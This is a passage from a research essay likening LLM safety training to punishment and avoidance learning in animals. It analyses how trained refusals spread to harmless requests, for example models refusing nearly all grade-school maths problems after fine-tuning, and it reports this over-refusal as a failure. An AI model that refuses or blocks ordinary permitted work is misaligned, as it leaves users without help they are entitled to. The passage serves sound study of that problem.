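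If this explanation is right, anything that persuades people to avoid less should also help them learn that the danger has gone. Pittig found this in an earlier study, where a reward for not avoiding reduced protection from extinction. Wong and Pittig tested the idea again with 100 people, replacing the button with a percentage slider like the one in Kesim and colleagues' experiment. For half the participants, a higher setting also reduced a payment of up to 4 cents per trial. The danger signal then appeared for 12 trials without shocks, after which the slider disappeared.

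This time the paid and unpaid groups did not show the expected difference in protection from extinction. The slider may be part of the reason. A person who sets it to 60% on all 12 trials would escape every shock only about 0.2% of the time if the danger were still there, so getting no shocks is strong evidence of safety even for someone who avoids quite a lot. Only people who set it at or near 100% learn almost nothing. The null result makes it doubtful that a small payment reliably helps, but it doesn't count heavily against the idea that complete avoidance keeps people from learning that the danger has passed.

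### When avoidance has a price

Clicking a button or jumping a barrier requires little or no sacrifice. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, studied avoidance that meant giving up access to food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for food, and a tone warned them of a shock through the floor. They could avoid the shock by stepping onto a platform, but they couldn't reach the lever from there. Each of these rats had a partner that couldn't avoid shocks and received them only when the first rat did. Both groups therefore had the same experience of tones and shocks, and differed only in whether they could avoid the shocks.

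In three preregistered experiments, a history of avoidance did not clearly change how quickly fear faded after the shocks stopped, whether the researchers removed the platform during extinction or left it in place. Avoidance fell significantly after one session. By the third day of extinction in the second experiment, none of the rats met the researchers' criterion for persistent avoidance, which was spending more than half of the tone on the platform. In the third experiment, which had a shorter extinction phase, two of 11 rats kept avoiding at a similar level in later tests.

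With about a dozen rats in each group, López-Moraga and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as in Solomon's dogs, whose avoidance continued unchanged for 200 trials. They suggest that the rats differed because staying on the platform meant losing food. This gave a rat a reason to step down, and once it did, it learned that the tone was harmless. The rats' avoidance was also never complete, since even at the end of training they spent only 70–75% of the tone on the platform.

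However, avoidance can persist even when it means losing food. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an experiment by Bravo-Rivera and colleagues that used the same kind of platform. The researchers removed the platform and stopped the shocks until the rats no longer froze at the tone. When they put the platform back, many of the rats' avoidance responses returned, even though the rats lost food by avoiding. Those studies trained rats for ten days and found persistent avoidance in about a quarter of them, whereas López-Moraga and colleagues trained theirs for two. Longer training does seem to make avoidance more persistent. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for eight days with rats trained for 20. Some rats in both groups still avoided at the first test, but an hour later avoidance had fallen only in the eight-day group.

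People also keep up some avoidance after a danger ends, even when it means giving up rewards. In *Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior* (Sheynin, Beck and colleagues, 2014), 122 students played a game in which they earned points by shooting at an enemy spaceship. A coloured signal warned of bombs that could destroy up to 25 points. Players could hide from the bombs, but couldn't shoot while hiding. The bombs stopped after 12 trials, but players still hid some of the time when the signal appeared. Those who had seen lights marking the safe periods during the first 12 trials gave up hiding more readily, evidently because the lights had shown them clearly when there was no danger.

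### When punishment stops

A punished response often returns when the punishment ends, as it did in Honig and Slivka's pigeons. According to Solomon's review, the response may recover completely after a weak shock, only partly after a stronger one, and not at all after a very strong one. It is therefore misleading to describe the effects of punishment as always temporary or always permanent.

An animal that has stopped making a punished response faces the same problem as a dog that always jumps, because it can't discover that the punishment is over without trying the response again. The pressure to try is usually different, though. In many of the experiments where the effect of punishment wore off quickly, the punished response was the only way to get food, so the animal had to try it or go hungry.

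Even mild punishment can have lasting effects when the experimenter provides another way to get the reward. Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. After the animals stopped, the experimenters opened a new route to food, and the animals never used the old one again. In preliminary observations, researchers in Solomon's laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When only horsemeat was available, the puppies would starve rather than eat it.

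Persistence therefore depends on the animal's alternatives and on what it gives up, not just on whether training used punishment or avoidance. Punishment can suppress a response for a long time if the animal has a comfortable alternative, and an avoidance response can fade within days if it makes the animal miss meals.

### The conditions that favour persistence

Avoidance lasts longest when it requires little effort or sacrifice. People in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments lost nothing by clicking, and Solomon's dogs could jump easily, so they had no reason to try stopping. The rats on the platform had a strong reason because they were hungry. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from comparing studies that also differed in species, length of training and whether the response ended the signal. The human studies with a competing reward tested it more directly, and their results were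 mixed.

Avoidance is also more likely to persist if the avoider can always make the response. When it sometimes can't, it gets to see what happens without the response. A single lapse can be informative, but long periods of forced exposure have a less certain effect, because the avoider may treat them as a special case and resume avoiding once it can respond again.

The most important condition is that avoidance keeps the avoider from seeing that the danger has gone. If the avoider could see this, avoidance would not last long, even if it took little effort and was always available. The remedy is to show the avoider what happens when it doesn't avoid. A developer could do this for a language model by training it on the answers it would have withheld. In people, Vervliet and Indekeu found that avoidance fell more when they left the button on the screen and asked people not to click it than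 when they removed it. The people who could see the button were learning that the blue lamp was safe in the same situation where they would later decide whether to click.

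## Does safety training work like punishment?

Punishment and avoidance are procedures, so comparing safety training with them doesn't require a view on whether a language model can feel fear or pain. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) defined punishment as a response bringing on an unpleasant event and avoidance as a response preventing one. Fear was one of six mechanisms Church considered to explain punishment. Another was that a shock makes a rat jump back from the lever, which keeps it from pressing. The comparison with language models is useful if similar procedures lead to similar behaviour, even if the mechanisms differ.

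Punishment has to depend on the response, and a penalty for an unsafe answer does, because the developer calculates it from that answer. The word "unpleasant" is harder to apply to a model. Psychologists often call an event unpleasant if animals will work to escape it, but a model in training can't escape a change to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a model, a penalty is a change that makes an answer less likely.

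In some ways this makes models easier to study than animals. Church reviewed experiments in which punishment strengthened the response it followed, whereas a small enough update against an answer always makes that answer less likely. Doughty and colleagues found that most punishment experiments left it unclear whether the signal or the shock itself suppressed the response. This ambiguity does not arise with a deployed model, because it receives no penalties and its refusals can depend only on the request and the text around it.

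### What each training signal resembles

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals contains no penalty. It most resembles rewarding a competing response. If an owner rewards a dog for sitting when visitors arrive, the dog jumps up at them less, even though the owner never punished jumping, because it can't sit and jump at the same time. The comparison is still loose, because the dog has to sit before it can earn a reward, whereas fine-tuning gives the model the whole refusal to imitate.

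Preference training resembles punishing one response while rewarding another, as Solomon's laboratory did with its puppies. However, the dispreferred answer in a preference pair often comes from a person or another model. Training then lowers the probability of an answer that the model might never have written, whereas an experimenter can only punish an animal for something it did.

Reinforcement learning is the training method most like laboratory punishment, because the model produces an answer and the consequence follows. But the penalty often depends on how the model's other answers scored. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes new answers in every round of training. For each request, GRPO collects a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the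 group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. An answer with a good score can therefore become less likely if the group's average was higher.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request: three refusals that score 1 and one harmful answer that scores 0. Normalizing these scores within the group gives about 0.58 for each refusal and −1.73 for the harmful answer. Scoring refusals 0 and the harmful answer −1 or −10 would give the same results. When only two scores are possible for a request, withholding a reward and imposing a penalty are therefore the same thing in this kind of training, although a missing food pellet and a shock are very different events for an animal.

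For refusals, the same update looks like avoidance training, because refusing avoids the low score. Like Solomon's dogs, which always jumped, the model may also never try the behaviour that would have turned out better. If all four of its answers to a harmless request are refusals with equal scores, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

### How training on one request changes another

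Refusal can spread without any penalty because all requests share the same parameters. An update that makes a refusal likelier after one request also changes the probabilities after others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, broke this effect into three parts. For a single token and a small update,

$$\Delta \log \pi_t(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A_t(x_o)\, K_t(x_o, x_u)\, G_t(x_u, y_u)$$

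Here *x<sub>u</sub>* is the request used in the update, *y<sub>u</sub>* is its target answer, and *x<sub>o</sub>* is another request whose answer a researcher observes. The left side is the change in the log-probability of each possible answer *y* to *x<sub>o</sub>*, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The term *G* gives the update its direction and size. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the target answer, so it shrinks as the model learns. The term *A* converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability, and depends only on the model's current probabilities for the observed request.

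*K* measures how similar the two requests are for this model. It compares how slight changes to the model's parameters would move its scores for each request. If the same changes raise the same scores for both requests, *K* is large, and training on one request strongly affects the other. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two are similar by this measure, but has little effect on digits that look different.

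They then followed language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 5,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning made the models more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, even though the data never paired that question with that answer. They suggest this may explain some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning. Refusals should be an extreme case, since hundreds of different harmful requests have nearly the same answer.

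Lu and colleagues applied the formula to refusal. They estimated the similarity between harmful requests and benign neighbours, using 25 of each, and found that it started high and stayed about the same throughout supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to refuse without learning to treat the two kinds of request differently. In the early and middle parts of training, a small Qwen model's probability of refusing even rose to about 10% for ordinary requests, such as a question about what happens when a hurricane forms.

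To test whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained models to represent harmful requests and benign neighbours differently before training them to refuse. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of OR-Bench prompts the model answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. The result supports the explanation, although the extra stage also gave the models examples of benign neighbours, which might have helped in other ways.

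The formula gives no reason to expect a penalty to spread further than an imitated refusal. Preference training adds a second term of the same form, with the opposite sign, for the dispreferred answer, and the similarity in one term does not automatically extend further than the similarity in the other. People seem to differ, since harmful outcomes spread much further than harmless ones in Norbury and colleagues' best-fitting model. A penalty could still have broader effects in a language model, but only through the size of the updates, the answers involved or how the lost probability is redistributed.

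### Where the lost probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one answer, the probability it loses shifts to other answers. Ren and Sutherland found that most of it goes to the answer that was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. Answers with moderate or low probabilities can also lose probability. The effect is strongest when the penalized answer was already unlikely and one other answer was dominant.

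A small calculation shows how this could produce over-refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, gives careful partial help 15% of the time and gives a harmful answer 5% of the time. One update against the harmful answer (with a step size of 1, applied directly to the three raw scores) changes these probabilities to 90%, 9% and 1%. The careful answer loses more probability than the harmful one, although the update penalized only the harmful one.

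If the 80% answer is harmful instead, with refusal at 15% and a different harmful answer at 5%, the same update has the opposite effect. Penalizing the 5% answer raises the 80% answer to 90% and reduces refusals from 15% to 9%. Whether penalizing an answer increases or reduces refusals therefore depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

Ren and Sutherland observed the squeezing effect during DPO, where it competes with the part of training that makes the preferred answer more likely. Every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability shifted to text made up of the tokens that were already most likely at each step. The average log-probability of that text rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

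Training meant to strengthen refusals can weaken them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these prompts, so for more than 70% of them both answers in the pair were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. In a simpler test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose two answers differed most by their measure, the refusal rate no longer fell.

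Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found the reverse after penalizing harmful answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes those answers less likely without supplying a preferred one, raised Mistral-7B's average over-refusal rate across three test sets from 13.5% to 68.3%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to 59.7%. The NPO result shows that widespread refusal can follow a penalty even when training supplies no refusals to imitate. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a model trained only to imitate refusals, so their results can't show whether the penalty made over-refusal worse than imitation would have.

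Squeezing may also limit what reinforcement learning can correct. *SPS* (2026), a study of training on mathematics problems, describes probability moving towards tokens that are already dominant, so the model explores fewer alternatives. If the same happens with refusals, the model will rarely write the helpful answers that reinforcement learning would need to reward.

### A distance illustration

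A toy calculation shows why the location of a contrast example matters. Requests lie on a line, and the similarity between two of them is exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them. Each request has a refusal strength, which favours refusing if positive and answering if negative. Training on a harmful request at 0 adds a refusal strength of 1 there. A benign request at 1 then gets a refusal strength of exp(−1), or about 0.37.

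Now add a contrast example with a strength of 0.6 in favour of answering. At any position *x*, the total refusal strength is

$$R(x) = e^{-|x|} - 0.6\,e^{-|x-m|}$$

where *m* is the position of the contrast example. The table gives the result without a contrast example and with one placed at 1 or at 5.

| Position of the request | No contrast example | Contrast example at 1 | Contrast example at 5 |
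|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the harmful request) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1 (benign neighbour) | 0.37 | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| −1 (neighbour on the other side) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 5 (unrelated request) | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The close contrast example changes the response to the neighbour from a refusal to an answer, but it also cuts refusal of the harmful request to 0.78. The distant example hardly affects either. An ordinary helpful answer about hurricanes may therefore do little to stop a model from refusing a question about killing a Python process. The close example also reduces refusal much less for the neighbour on the other side, which might resemble the harmful request in topic instead of wording.

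Continuing to train on both requests can reverse the loss at 0. Raising the strength of the harmful example to 1.25 and the contrast example to 0.69 restores the harmful request to 1.00 and keeps its neighbour at −0.23. Closer requests need larger opposing strengths, and training can't separate requests that the model can't distinguish at all.

This is an illustration, not a fitted model. Real requests differ in many ways at once, training can change their similarity, and refusal strength is not a probability. The numbers would be the same whether the refusal came from a penalty or an imitated example.

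### The price of a mistake

A model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as their wording allows and still refuse many harmless ones, because its training penalizes answering a harmful request more than refusing a harmless one. For example, a locksmith and a burglar could ask how to pick a lock in the same words, so even an ideal reader would have to estimate the chance of harm.

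Let *p* be that chance, *C<sub>H</sub>* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C<sub>R</sub>* the cost of refusing a harmless one. The other two outcomes cost nothing. Answering has an expected cost of *pC<sub>H</sub>*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C<sub>R</sub>*. Refusing is better when

$$pC_H > (1-p)C_R, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_R}{C_R+C_H}$$

The fraction on the right is the refusal threshold. If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A model with this threshold should refuse a request that is 90% likely to be harmless. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives the same rule for medical screening, where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

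Developers usually write rewards instead of penalties, but the conversion is simple. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) subtracts each action's reward from the best reward available in the same situation. Suppose a harmful answer scores −10, a helpful answer to a harmless request scores 1 and any refusal scores 0. The penalty is then 10 for answering a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one, so the threshold is 1/11. If refusing a harmful request scored 1 instead of 0, the penalty for answering it would rise to 11 and the threshold would fall to 1/12.

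Training can distort the relative weight of these penalties. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so if each request has only two possible scores, a gap of 10 points and a gap of 1 point produce equally strong updates. Training on harmful and harmless requests that look alike would then push the model towards a refusal threshold of one half, regardless of the threshold the developer intended. Variants of GRPO that leave out the division preserve the difference in size between the gaps.

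Imitation can also have hidden prices, such as the weight α that Xue and colleagues put on the loss for harmful requests. If a share *p* of the training requests with a certain wording is harmful, the refusal probability that minimizes the loss is

$$\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+(1-\alpha)(1-p)}$$

Refusal becomes more likely than answering once *p* exceeds 1 − α. This threshold is 10% when α is 0.9 and zero when α is 1. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious without penalizing any answer, and over-refusal after plain imitation doesn't rule out unequal weighting of the two kinds of error.

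The estimate of *p* also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, a request with that phrase is 95% likely to be harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the probability falls to 2%. At a threshold of 1/11, the model should refuse in the first setting and answer in the second. A model trained on many harmful requests could therefore estimate *p* accurately on its training data but be far too cautious in ordinary use.

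*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from measured refusal rates. Attaching a plain white, grey or black image to benign requests raised refusals by 20 to 39 percentage points, depending on the image's colour and size. The study then calculated how many times worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal for this extra caution to be worthwhile. That ratio varied by a factor of 2.4 between three models, but by a factor of 100 across plausible rates of harmful requests.

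Even with the right penalties, a model can misestimate risk. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* gives an example in which the true risk is 40%, above the threshold of one third, but an overconfident estimate of 23% leads to the wrong decision. Overestimating harm would cause the opposite mistake, a needless refusal that looks like deliberate caution.

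### Discrimination and caution

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the observer reports one of them. In the study of refusal, a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. With *H* and *F* as the rates of hits and false alarms,

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\frac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. The criterion, *c*, is lower when the model refuses more readily and zero when it favours neither response. The formulas assume that the evidence of harm follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of request.

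A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2.2, as does a model that refuses 80% and 9%. The two distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in how readily they refuse. A third model that refuses 70% and 30% has the same over-refusal rate as the first but a *d′* of only about 1.0, so the over-refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is cautious or bad at distinguishing the requests.

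Caution can explain a lot of over-refusal. If half of all requests are harmful and the penalty for answering one is ten times the penalty for refusing a harmless request, a model with a *d′* of 2.2 minimizes its expected penalty by refusing about half of the harmless requests. If the model were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it could refuse fewer harmless requests under the same penalties.

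*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether system prompts change how well models distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones or how readily they refuse. The study gave 13 models the same requests with different system prompts. The average criterion, which is lower when models refuse more readily, was 0.302 when the prompts emphasized refusing unsafe requests and 0.553 when they emphasized answering. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. Adding more explicit rules and a default for uncertain cases also made models readier to refuse, but average *d′*, which measures how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, rose only from 2.36 to 2.41.

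The same model can become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. Discrimination also matters, since *d′* varied greatly between models. The absolute figures need some care, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, and tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also points to a bias towards refusal. Instructions that emphasised safety increased over-refusal, and models favoured refusal tokens even when other openings were available.

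The same calculation shows roughly what penalties change during training. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' average rates and counts every failed attack as a refusal of a harmful request.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 46.1% | 13.5% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| | DPO | 16.9% | 59.7% | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| | NPO | 5.3% | 68.3% | 1.1 | −1.0 |
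| Llama3-8B | Original | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| | DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| | NPO | 2.6% | 89.8% | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 18.1% | 15.1% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| | DPO | 6.3% | 56.8% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| | NPO | 7.4% | 55.1% | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The criterion fell in all six trained versions, while *d′* fell clearly in four, hardly changed in one and rose slightly in one. Most of the added safety therefore came with a greater readiness to refuse rather than better discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts. The values are approximate because many of the harmful prompts were disguised attacks, and an attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse.

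Signal detection analysis can distinguish caution from poor discrimination, but finding out why the model became more cautious takes other evidence. Unequal penalties for wrongly complying and wrongly refusing could lower the criterion, *c*, but so could refusals spreading from harmful requests to similar benign ones. If training raises refusal strength equally for both kinds of request, *c* falls and *d′* stays the same.

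### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One approach is to check whether a model internally distinguishes requests that its answers treat alike. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary benign ones. The classifiers did this well, but they also labelled prompts that tend to cause over-refusal as malicious, which suggests that the models represent these prompts and malicious ones similarly. However, the classifiers' training data included no harmless prompts that resembled malicious ones, so they may have learned to detect alarming topics or words. As with Honig's birds without a contrast, nothing in their training taught them where harm ended. It would be fairer to train classifiers on matched harmful and harmless requests, then test them on new pairs.

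In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use matched pairs, in a more precise test. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so the right answer changes while the knowledge needed stays the same. Each question has a score for how much the tool would improve the situation. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against this score measures its discrimination, and the score at which the rate crosses one half measures its caution.

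Dong and colleagues changed a model's criterion, or how readily it said "yes", without significantly changing its discrimination by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination and also moved the criterion. They also tested 16 models with reversed questions and found that the apparent caution of four was mostly a preference for the word "No".

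The tool questions don't involve harmful requests, but the same design could be used to study them. A researcher could write a series of requests on the same topic with gradually stronger evidence of harmful intent, then measure how often the model refuses each one. A confused model's refusal rate would rise gradually, while a cautious model's would rise steeply and pass 50% when the evidence was still weak. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, wouldn't vary caution alone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that temperature changed both discrimination and the criterion across 168,000 factual trials.

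Measuring a model's estimate of harm separately from its decision would also help. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* asks models for a probability in one conversation, then presents the same evidence in a new conversation and asks for both a probability and an action. If the probability changes, the model's belief has shifted. If the probability stays the same but the action is wrong for the stated costs, the model has misapplied the costs. If a model refused a lock-picking question, an 80% estimate of harm would suggest poor discrimination or an exaggerated view of the risk, while a 15% estimate would fit a refusal threshold of 1/11.

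To test whether refusals come from the relative penalties for mistakes or from refusal spreading to requests that resemble harmful training examples, a developer could train copies of a model on the same requests with different penalties, using a method that preserves the difference. If answering a harmful request is penalized ten times as heavily as refusing a harmless one, the threshold for refusal is a 1/11 probability of harm. Equal penalties raise it to 1/2. If penalties explain the refusals, the copy trained with equal penalties should answer requests that it rates as 30% likely to be harmful, which the other copy would refuse, but still refuse those it rates at 70%. If spread explains them, refusal should instead depend on how similar a request is to the harmful training examples, even among requests that the model rates as equally risky.

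## Do trained refusals spread to similar harmless requests?

The first evidence came in 2023, when Bianchi and colleagues varied the amount of safety training and found that too much caused over-refusal. The wording of the refusals may have contributed. Kim and Kim later sampled 256 examples from the same dataset and found that most answers containing a refusal opened with a stock phrase and then gave a reason. Answers to requests about very different harms therefore began similarly, and each example pushed the model towards the same few tokens.

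To find out how closely a harmless request must resemble a harmful one before the model refuses it, researchers need harmless requests that vary in their similarity to the training data. Varying the amount of training doesn't show this. Xue and colleagues made some of these requests by removing the harm from the training requests and rewording what was left.

### Requests with the harm removed

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and write a new request that kept those events but dropped the harm. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became one about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". To check each new request, they gave it back to GPT-4o and repeated the process if the model didn't answer.

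GPT-4o then rewrote every stripped request at three levels, each allowing more change than the last. Level 1 kept all the people, objects and actions and changed only the wording. At level 2 GPT-4o could drop one of them, and at level 3 it could drop any number. The level 3 version of the filing-cabinet request is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Xue and colleagues tested these requests on two models. They trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that rarely refuses, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and they trained Llama 2 to refuse after a short, compliant-sounding opening. In one condition, only the refusals affected training (α = 1). In the other, benign requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight (α = 0.2). The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

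| Requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, with benign data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, with benign data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stripped | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

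Refusal clearly spread. Llama 3 went from refusing under 4% of the stripped requests to refusing all of them, or 71% when benign data was given most of the weight. This may be because of gaps in the training data. If filing cabinets appear only in a request the model must refuse, nothing in the data shows that the problem is the break-in rather than the cabinet. Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train on the stripped requests too, with helpful answers.

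Adding benign data made Llama 2 less likely to refuse but hardly more selective. It lowered the refusal rate by 28 to 30 percentage points at every distance. Between the stripped requests and level 3, the rate fell by 35 points with benign data and by 33 points without it. Llama 3's gradient was almost flat when refusals were the only training data, like those of Honig's pigeons that had no contrast. With benign data, its refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as distance increased. The Llama 2 results make it doubtful that this steeper slope shows greater selectivity. Llama 3 may also have only become less likely to refuse, since its refusal rate without benign data was too close to 100% to show much of a slope.

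Part of the slope existed before the training. Llama 2 had refused 22% of the stripped requests but only 3% of the level 3 versions, presumably because the stripped requests sounded riskier. Training with benign data raised Llama 2's refusals above these starting rates by 45, 50, 47 and 29 points as the distance grew, so the effect weakened substantially only at the last step. Llama 3's increases shrank more regularly, from 68 points to 67, 61 and 43.

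The three levels are also a crude scale, because they come from instructions to GPT-4o and nothing ensures that the steps between them are equal. A rewrite can change more than distance. For example, the level 2 version of the filing-cabinet request dropped the word "legally". Xue and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have missed subtle harmful intent in some of the stripped requests, so some refusals may have been correct.

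### Refusal of ordinary tasks

To see whether refusal spread beyond similar requests, Xue and colleagues also tested the uncensored Llama 3 on ordinary tasks after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training used benign data from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and helpful answers. The table again shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Harmless requests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
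|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 2.1 |
| General requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 6.7 |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Hard borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every maths problem, even though its training data included about 22,000 benign examples. Resemblance to harmful requests can't easily explain this, because school maths doesn't use alarming words. Resemblance might explain the refusals of database queries, since Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" are alarming in other settings.

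The model also refused maths problems more often than general requests, and more often than the level 3 rewrites in the earlier test, although that test may have used a different weight α. Refusal may depend on how far a request is from the benign training data as well as from the harmful data. Koala's requests look like Alpaca's, so the helpful answers in training may have made the model less likely to refuse them. Maths problems look less like Alpaca's instructions, and the model may have defaulted to the opening it was trained on most. Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

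The other two models trained by imitation also refused many ordinary tasks, but they differed in which ones they refused most. Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the maths problems and 74% of the database queries, while Llama 2, with the compliant-sounding openings, refused 51% of the maths problems and 10% of the queries. How far refusal spreads evidently depends a lot on the model and the form of the training examples.

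The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both unsafe questions and questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. When safety training came first, the models lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Neither happened when safety training came second. The study's explanation is that safety refusals can suppress answering in general if more refusal training follows.

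These are small models with deliberately simple safety training, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about how often commercial products refuse. In tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15–45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

### Penalties and imitation

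Supervised fine-tuning made models refuse maths and database queries more than reinforcement learning did, although only reinforcement learning penalises unsafe answers. If penalties made refusal spread as punishment is supposed to, reinforcement learning should have had the broader effect. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, both methods brought refusal close to 100%, so that result can't show which method spreads refusal further to harmless requests that closely resemble unsafe ones.

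In Zhang and colleagues' study, the over-refusal that penalties produced also didn't spread to arithmetic. After negative preference optimization, Llama3-8B refused 90% of borderline harmless prompts but still solved 73.5% of GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 75.8% before that training. Mistral-7B's score fell from 42.6% to 39.4%, and DPO slightly raised both models' scores. A model that refused most maths problems couldn't have kept these scores.

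The two studies give evidence against the idea that penalties always cause broader refusal than imitation. They don't show that penalties cause narrower refusal, because the training methods differ in other ways. The reinforcement learning that Xue and colleagues used maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, and KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets how much that movement counts against it. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful, solving a maths problem and refusing it earn the same reward. The KL term then favours whatever the starting model did, which was to solve the problem. Supervised fine-tuning as Xue and colleagues used it has no such term. The anchor to the starting model could explain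 the whole difference on maths, and a developer could add one to supervised fine-tuning without adding a penalty.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and an uncensored model rarely refuses a maths problem, so there is seldom a refusal for training to reinforce. Training a model to imitate answers from another source can change its behaviour more widely, even when those answers are helpful.

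The fine-tuned model was also safer on SorryBench, a set of 450 harmful requests. It complied with 1.4% of them, while the model trained with reinforcement learning complied with 8.2%. On the other two harmful test sets, both models complied with almost no requests. Some of the fine-tuned model's extra over-refusal may have come with its extra safety, but a seven-point difference seems too small to account for the 96-point difference on maths.

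The starting model also complicates the result. Llama 3 had been trained to refuse before someone uncensored it, so the new training may have restored its earlier refusals instead of teaching new ones. Xue and colleagues' search for stock phrases could also obscure moderate differences, but it is unlikely to turn a rate near zero into one near 100%.

A fair comparison of training with and without a penalty would therefore need the same anchor in both. Training would also need to stop when each copy of the model reached the same harmful compliance rate. Otherwise, a difference in over-refusal could just reflect a difference in safety.

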